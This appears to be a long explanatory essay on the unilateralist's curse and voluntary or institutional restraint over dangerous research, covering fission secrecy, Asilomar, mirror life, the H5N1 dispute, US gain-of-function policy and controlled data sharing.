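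Real juries also talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that when a model allows for discussion or mistrials, jurors can have good reason to vote honestly, and a unanimous rule then leads to fewer errors than any other. Giving everyone a veto is therefore most dangerous when people decide separately.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The formula assumes independent errors, but researchers who trained together and read the same journals will often be wrong in the same way. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten groups that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems, each with a 90 percent chance of judging correctly whether a proposal would help. If the proposal is harmful and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group supports it is 65 percent. If they all make exactly the same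 errors, the chance is 10 percent, the same as for one group.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If half the variance in people's errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five people releases a finding worth −1 falls from 58 to about 41 percent. For ten people, it falls from 82 to about 54 percent.

Shared errors make the curse milder, but they also weaken the remedies. If everyone has overlooked the same danger, a vote will not reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues note that voting can still work when people's errors are somewhat correlated, but it helps if people form their opinions separately before comparing them.

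### Is unilateral action mostly good?

Hornbein (2020) argues the opposite in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. People already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of lost funding, lawsuits and prison, and a general principle of conformity would add to it. Hornbein lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Hornbein concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm.

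Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, including that the principle might not have improved history. In 2013 they called it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. The curse may also have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. They suspect that this deference has weakened in science, which now gives prizes for originality, but they accept that if it persists, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

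Whistleblowers are the hardest case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers released.

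A simpler answer is that the model doesn't fit whistleblowing. In the model, other people's silence is evidence of harm because they are assumed to want what is best for everyone. Officials whom a leak would embarrass have another reason to stay silent, so their silence is weak evidence that the leak would be harmful. The principle therefore gives whistleblowers little reason to defer to the people they would expose. It applies much better to a dozen virologists who have no stake in hiding a result and still think it should stay secret.

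Hornbein accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but says that the harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. But the harms of the mousepox experiment were not widely understood, since two committees approved it without seeing how it might help an attacker. Hornbein is right, though, that the curse can't show whether a particular finding is harmful. The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 also assume that good and bad initiatives are equally common. In most of science the good ones are far more common, and much less caution is appropriate.

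### Where other safeguards are missing

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that existing institutions often keep the curse under control. Suppose a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. Many others are searching too, so the most optimistic among them may well be wrong. The researcher should still pass the molecule on, because many later stages of drug development are designed to catch dangerous side effects. Similarly, a market economy benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

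Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. One of his examples is research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous. The scientists involved defended it by citing the usual internal reviews and the value of knowledge, but these defenses had developed for ordinary research, not rare catastrophes. Because data on such catastrophes is also scarce, estimates of the risk vary widely, and the most optimistic one is likely to be further from the truth.

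Later trials make the malaria researcher's optimism harmless. Because publication is usually irreversible, any check on a dangerous finding has to come first.

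## Restraint by scientists themselves

The people who make a dangerous discovery are often the only ones who know about it at first, so they have the earliest chance to contain it. Voluntary restraint usually starts when one person sees the danger and tries to persuade the few others who could go ahead with the work. If they agree, they hold back until there are rules or a defence. Nobody can force them to keep the agreement, and a single refusal may end it, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

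Scientists can withhold their results or refrain from the research itself. In 1940 American physicists kept studying nuclear fission but did not publish their results. In 1974 biologists stopped certain experiments and publicly explained why. More recently, biologists have published a long account of the danger from "mirror life" and asked that nobody create it. All three groups acted on their own initiative, whereas influenza researchers paused work on the H5N1 virus only after a public outcry.

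### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, started asking for secrecy years before anyone knew how to produce one. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted to make money from the patents he had taken out to control its use.

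News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each uranium atom that split released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered Leo Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean taking every precaution in case the possibility was real.

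On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to do the same experiments. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls asking that nothing be published if fission turned out to release neutrons. According to Weart, the letter was more tentative. It said that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on anything, and for weeks no cable came. Fermi also wrote to Paris, two days after Szilard, and didn't mention secrecy. The French team assumed that the Americans had abandoned the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

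Szilard and Fermi had just found the same result that the French paper reported, that uranium fission releases neutrons. Germany had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi, who still disliked secrecy, accepted the majority's wish to delay publication. The French paper didn't give the number of neutrons per fission, so that number could still be kept secret.

At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Authors would still submit their papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr cooperated, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results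 from military experts.

Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and his team found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact. If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. They had also learned of an American news release about related work in Washington, which suggested that the secret was already out. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, also attributes the refusal to an American publication that appeared before everyone had joined the agreement.

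In April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same. Weart calls the outcome a disastrous failure for Szilard, but withholding the estimate might not have gained much time. *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge that year. The French estimate made that possibility more credible, but German physicists could eventually have measured the number themselves.

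### The physicists' own censorship

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish on it. The US government would not intervene. When Szilard pressed its uranium committee to do so in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. By then Szilard had withheld one of his own papers on reactors. He had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet established their reputations.

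The most valuable secret concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, and kept it secret only after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him as well. German scientists later measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

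Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Some later historians are more doubtful, because they think German officials knew that purer graphite might work but expected heavy water to be cheaper. The German project was also far smaller than the American one, so the Germans could have used the figure to avoid a mistake and still been a long way from a bomb.

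The gaps in this informal system became obvious in June 1940, when the Physical Review printed a letter from two physicists at Berkeley. They had completed an important step towards making plutonium but hadn't noticed its relevance to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. People can't withhold a result if they don't know it is dangerous, and explaining the danger to everyone who might discover such a result would have spread the secret further.

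Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee under the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, but Weart places it around the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers. Authors didn't have to recognise the danger themselves, and Breit promised that they would eventually get credit, with the original date on their work. Within weeks he and his colleagues controlled all American publication on fission.

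The fall of France was a major reason Breit's plan won support. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Breit also had the standing that Szilard had lacked, and he needed agreement only from American editors and physicists, since the war had already silenced the French and British.

The physicists' silence about fission was itself a clue to secret work on a bomb. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the Physical Review that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause. The bookseller Ptak writes that the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In early 1942 Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses and found none. He also noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were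 working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Flerov had guessed correctly, but it is unclear how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on British work. The gap in the journals would have been harder to notice if the censors had let more harmless papers through.

None of this slowed American research on the bomb. The physicists wanted to keep their results from Germany, and they went on to build the weapon Szilard had feared.

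### Asilomar

Biologists in the 1970s worried more about accidents than about deliberate misuse. They had learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents with DNA that could enter a common gut bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

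In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. Berg's group had no evidence that either kind was dangerous, but nobody could show that they were safe. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the pause. They settled on graded containment, with stronger precautions for experiments that seemed riskier. These ranged from little more than ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. The participants advised against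 a few experiments altogether. Most researchers could go back to work, which made the rules much easier to accept than a ban. ORF Middle East credits the meeting with influencing both the National Institutes of Health's rules for such research and the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world now use.

The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans, on which participants could hardly have agreed in a few days. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetics. Outsiders had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

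Asilomar deserves its reputation as an example of how to organise a pause. Scientists raised the alarm before any accident, stopped work for several months, and agreed on precautions that officials could adopt and later relax. Asilomar is weaker evidence that restraint can prevent a catastrophe. The experiments proved much less dangerous than people had feared, so a laboratory that ignored the moratorium would probably have caused no harm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the moratorium as a mistake.

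### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread irreversibly through people, animals, crops and wild ecosystems.

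In *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) quotes a 1992 letter to the journal *Science* and a 2010 magazine article that both raised the idea that mirror life might be dangerous. Even so, mirror bacteria became a leading candidate when about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation, as Stephen Ornes describes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the foundation awarded a $3 million grant that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Also in 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life.

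In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates and some recipients of the 2019 grant, published a warning about mirror bacteria in Science. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks. In a recommendation reproduced by GMWatch, the group called for a ban on any research aimed at making mirror bacteria and for funders to state that they would not pay for it.

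They also released a 299-page technical report (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). Publishing so much about a danger that didn't yet exist could create an attention hazard, though much of the relevant science was already in print. Secrecy would have left well-meaning scientists unaware of the danger. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the report warned that ordinary research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. Jonathan Jones, a co-author, told TSL, the plant science laboratory where he works, that the group wanted others to scrutinise its findings.

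The length of the 2024 report on mirror bacteria helped to persuade people. Szilard and Weisskopf had sent Joliot-Curie only one letter and a cable when they asked him to delay publishing. Researchers who had spent years on mirror biology were unlikely to drop their goal without seeing the full argument, and critics could not have checked a summary. Publishing the report was less dangerous because a malicious reader in 2024 could not have built a mirror bacterium, which left time to make rules. It was still a risk, because the report will remain available when the technology is better.

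### An undeclared moratorium

The warning led to meetings in California, Paris, Manchester and Washington in 2025. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes a press report in which Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to. Many of those who met in Paris still thought self-regulation was not enough.

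*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) calls on scientists to explain the danger of mirror bacteria clearly, funders to refuse money for making them, and governments to set firm limits with advice from people outside the field. The paper says that mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away, but that an investment of $500 million to $1 billion might bring them closer. Few laboratories could raise that much quietly, which gives funders unusual influence. But the refusals have to be widespread, or researchers will look for another funder. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some funders have already ruled out such work.

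Governments have moved more slowly. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board proposed a global forum to define "red lines". The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose members include several scientists from Chinese institutions, is preparing recommendations for governments. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) still described a global moratorium as something that might happen. Nobody is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, so in practice researchers are observing a moratorium that no authority has declared. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away.

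### Where a ban should begin

Mirror molecules tend to last longer in the body than natural ones, which makes them promising as drugs, and chemists can already make many of them without any mirror organism. Banning only the creation of mirror organisms would therefore do little harm to medicine, but it would leave scientists free to complete every step except the last. A less careful group could then create the organism.

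Some biologists suggest stopping earlier, for example before anyone makes a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. That would leave a wider margin of safety but could block research on drugs. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a Geneva meeting in June where Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping rules that try to anticipate every danger. More than 125 people attended an October 2025 workshop in Washington and left divided over a red line, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

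In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) want to replace the argument over a ban with a more nuanced public debate about the technologies that come before mirror life. Two of the five authors are synthetic biologists who work on the kinds of molecule at issue. They know what would be lost under a broad ban, but they also have an interest in avoiding one. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that scientists may defend their own line of research even if it would make mirror bacteria possible.

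Other critics doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told Ireland that some short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones and is unconvinced by a warning this early. One expert told Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that he didn't take the threat seriously at all because nobody had come close to making mirror life.

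These objections weaken the case for a broad ban more than the case for a narrow one. If Perrin is right, the world loses very little by forgoing an organism with few known uses, but if he is wrong, creating it could do enormous harm. A broad ban has real drawbacks, so it needs better evidence of danger. GESDA notes that philanthropies concerned with existential risk have funded much of the recent alarm, which makes outside checks valuable. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings.

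Researchers could get better evidence by testing how immune systems and antibiotics interact with mirror molecules, without making anything close to a living cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for such work. According to a Longterm Wiki summary of its analysis, filling gaps in knowledge could also bring the threat closer.

### When restraint holds

The fission case is really two attempts, since the physicists failed in 1939 and largely succeeded a year later.

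| | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | A few laboratories in four countries | American editors and physicists | Laboratories worldwide | A small field, and its funders |
| View of the threat | Most thought a bomb remote | War made it urgent | Most accepted that the risk was unknown | Broad agreement, some dissent |
| Cost of waiting | Lost credit and funding | Delayed credit | Months of delay | Small for a narrow ban |
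| Distance from the capability | Key experiments under way | Key results in hand | Technique in use | Ten to 30 years |
| Outcome | Failed | Held | Held until rules arrived | Holding so far |

Restraint is easier when few groups can do the work, but small numbers aren't enough. Joliot-Curie's team was one of only two then doing the decisive experiment, and its refusal was enough to end the plan to withhold results. The Asilomar moratorium involved far more laboratories, but they complied because the delay did little harm to any of them and they expected to resume soon.

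Whether a pause holds depends as much on its length as on the number of groups involved, so even a small field can fail to keep one for decades. Suppose each capable group has a 1 percent chance per year of breaking an agreement, independently of the others. The chance that a hundred groups all keep a seven-month pause is about 56 percent. For ten groups, the chance is 37 percent over ten years and only 5 percent over 30 years. The 1 percent figure is invented, and real groups influence one another, so one defection might lead to several more.

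The blog post *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026) points out that the 1974 moratorium ended once guidelines existed, whereas a ban on mirror organisms might have to be permanent. Graded containment is not an obvious alternative to a ban, because a single escape could be irreversible.

When a dangerous capability is still far off, researchers have less to give up, and funders can refuse to support the work before careers and companies depend on it. But there is also less evidence to support a warning, which makes the warning easier to call premature. Szilard complained in 1935 that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late.

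Some people will not be persuaded. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect that someone might try to create it because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risks, or want a weapon. More evidence might change the minds of the first two groups, but a promise among scientists does little to stop someone who wants a weapon. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that any system of rules must allow for people who break them, and that with mirror life the damage might have no limit.

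Scientists who agree to hold back will eventually be replaced by others who made no such promise. If mirror life takes 30 years to become feasible, many of the scientists who in 2024 gave up the goal of creating it will have retired by then.

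## Review by funders and journals

Grant conditions apply to everyone who accepts the money, including scientists who never joined a voluntary agreement with their peers. Funders, universities and journals can each assess whether a project is too dangerous and refuse to let it continue. Those who review a project later know more about its results but can prevent less of the harm.

| Stage | What reviewers see | Who decides | What they can still prevent |
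|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A plan and the researcher's own guess at the risks | The researcher and their institution | The experiment |
| Funding | The plan and an assessment of its risks and benefits | The funder, sometimes with outside advice | The experiment, unless someone else pays |
| Institutional committee | Laboratory procedures, and changes as the work goes on | Colleagues and safety staff | Accidents, and further steps after a surprise |
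| Manuscript | The finished result | Editors, sometimes with government advice | Wide circulation of the details |
| Data deposit | Sequences, measurements and software | Authors, editors and database operators | Easy reuse by strangers |

Early review can fail because nobody foresees the result, as happened with the mousepox experiment. Institutional committees have also had a narrow remit. In the United States, their rules grew out of the recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s, and the National Institutes of Health proposes extending them to all biological hazards in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

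### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it does. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. The true death rate may be lower, because mild cases can go unnoticed. But the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people with a death rate of about 2.5 percent, so an H5N1 strain that spread easily between people could be catastrophic even with a much lower death rate.

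In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of H5N1 that spread between ferrets, the animals most often used in place of people in flu research. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment, and NIH had paid for both projects.

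Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission because of possible misuse.

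In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish only if the authors removed the details needed to repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board thought the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the security risk. The board also worried that someone repeating the experiments might have an accident. The advice wasn't binding, but NIH accepted it and both journals held the papers. The plan was to give the full details to authorised researchers.

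In January 2012 the two teams and their colleagues, 39 people in all, agreed to pause research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The researchers ended it themselves after three of their leaders argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close.

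Opinion on the papers changed faster. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the WHO in Geneva and called for full publication. The US government then asked the NSABB to consider revised manuscripts. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), dated 29 and 30 March, the board unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision.

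The board now thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that the board also cited, without elaborating, new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that the board had found no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them and that no agency was willing to take on the job.

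NIH accepted the new advice in April, but the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). The government granted a licence at the end of that month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why the manuscript stage was too late

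When the board first met, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had announced his result. Removing the methods could neither hide the experiment's success nor prevent an accident with the viruses in the two laboratories. Meanwhile, the argument over publication was drawing attention to the work.

Redaction also depended on a system for sharing the details privately, which nobody could build in a few months. The government had time to prepare. The board had proposed a framework for overseeing such research in 2007, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the board was still waiting for an official response when the dispute began. If NIH had reviewed the proposals for this danger before funding them, it could have asked for a safer experiment or settled in advance who would receive the results.

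Earlier review would not have made the judgement easier. Board members with complete manuscripts changed their minds within four months, and Lewis and colleagues think the arguments about publication remain largely unresolved. Opponents say the scientists created a risk that didn't exist before, while supporters say the world needs to know which changes in wild viruses to look for. A funder would have faced the same disagreement with less information, but a mistaken refusal to fund the work would have been easier to reverse than a mistaken publication.

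### From lists to a funding ban

The US government issued its first policy for reviewing such research on 29 March 2012, the day before the board announced its reversal. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Reviewers could require a plan to reduce the risks. FAS (2012) explains that if milder measures were inadequate, the government could classify the research or stop paying for it. A second policy, in September 2014, gave universities a share of the work. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reports that federally funded scientists working with the listed pathogens had to alert their institutions to possible dangers.

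The lists made it fairly easy to tell whether the rules applied, but the mousepox experiment would not have been reviewed, because mousepox was not on them.

In October 2014 the government also stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It ended in December 2017, when the health department issued rules for deciding which of these experiments to fund. Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

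The Covid-19 pandemic, and suspicions that it had started in a laboratory, increased the pressure for tighter rules. In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that would send more studies to special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the policy as narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

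That policy never took full effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already drawn up procedures for the 2024 rules. NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. In June it ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. A Chinese news article, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

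### What the 2026 policy forbids

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), abandons the lists of pathogens and instead classifies research by its likely result and where it takes place.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Forbidden |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed if an independent board finds that it falls outside the forbidden category |
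| Work in countries of concern, or abroad by institutions or people of concern | Forbidden |
| Other foreign work that could pose a threat, where oversight is inadequate | Allowed only after an assessment of the risk |

The policy classes research as "dangerous gain-of-function" if it meets two conditions. First, the research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, weakening the protection that vaccines or medicines give, or recreating an extinct pathogen. Creating mirror organisms also counts. Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy says could include an information hazard. A funder could therefore apparently refuse a project because of what people might learn from it, even if the laboratory was perfectly safe.

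Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either gain-of-function category. If it might, they and a committee of at least five experts at their institution assess the risks and benefits. Before the government funds potentially dangerous work, the independent board reviews it, usually within 90 days. Each year, the board may also randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a forbidden result must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

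Journals have no comparable duty. The policy suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review for potentially dangerous papers. After H5N1, it makes sense to do most of the review before the experiment, but an editor might be the first person to review a dangerous result from privately funded work. The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and acknowledges that stopping it would take further legislation. It also exempts most purely computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

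### Too strict or too lax

The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) defends its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Many scientists find it unclear. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said that agencies could apply it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

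The policy's text supports Lipsitch's claim. It forbids work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and leaves work that could "potentially" lead to one open to review. It defines "potential" as more than a trivial likelihood but doesn't define "substantial". It also forbids dangerous gain-of-function research outright, while a footnote instructs readers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medicines and vaccines.

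The American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that stopping such broad categories of research will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The suspension of tuberculosis projects lends some support to this argument, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Other critics say there is too little control. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines in the executive order had passed without a new policy, and cited signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

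Both complaints can be true of the same system because dangerous projects are rare. In an invented example, suppose 10 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and reviewers flag nine of them along with 2 percent of the harmless ones. They will hold up about 200 harmless projects, so only about one flagged project in 23 will be dangerous, and they will still miss one dangerous project. Flagging more proposals might catch it but would delay many more harmless ones. The quality and speed of the second review therefore matter a great deal.

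How agencies will draw the line is still unclear. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance, a period that ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days. A list of federal notices in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, with entries up to 16 November, includes no such guidance from NIH and describes the flagged research as still paused.

### Sharing data with some people

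Berns's explanation of the H5N1 reversal suggests that the board might have continued to support redaction if someone had been ready to vet applicants and send them the redacted details. A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 had such an arrangement from the start.

The paper concerned companies that make DNA to order. Many check orders for dangerous sequences, usually by comparing them with known ones. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, explain that AI makes this harder because design tools can produce a protein that does the same job as a known one but has a very different sequence. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, a group from Microsoft, DNA companies and biosecurity organisations, used such tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, without making any of them. Existing screening software missed many of the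 new versions. The group worked with the software's makers to fix this, and the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work.

The full data could have helped someone get round the checks, but other scientists needed some of it to test the claims. The authors therefore gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who applicants are and why they want the material. Applicants for the more hazardous parts must meet stricter requirements. The geneticist Paul Keim had wanted a similar arrangement for botulinum toxin H.

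In early 2026 another group of researchers proposed in *Science* to grade pathogen data by risk, much like the safety levels already used for laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. The tightest controls would cover a small amount of new data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, partly because AI developers could train models on such data. The scheme could do little about data that people have already copied.

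Graded access still depends on someone's judgement of who is trustworthy. A vetted scientist can leak a file or have it stolen, and a capable researcher at an obscure university may find it harder to qualify than a mediocre one at a famous institute. Graded access suits data that only a few specialists need. It would have suited the H5N1 data less well, because health officials in many countries wanted to know which mutations to watch for.

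### Review before research begins

Esvelt wants review to start earlier still, before anyone does the experiment. Scientists usually hide their plans because they fear a rival will publish first, so they miss advice that might have made the work safer. Esvelt argues that if other experts had known about the horsepox project, they could have suggested ways to get the same benefits with less danger. The team might have tested horsepox as a vaccine without revealing that the virus was synthetic, or used a large virus with no deadly relative to show that large viruses could be assembled.

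One of the two forms of early review that Esvelt proposes is for fields where plans are fairly safe to discuss. Scientists would publish their plans and invite comments from anyone. His example is the gene drive, a technique for spreading an engineered change through a wild population. Before describing it in print, he and his colleagues consulted experts from several fields. They agreed that it would be hard to misuse, because it spreads slowly, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten by another gene drive. They also thought that people deserved a say before anyone altered an environment they shared.

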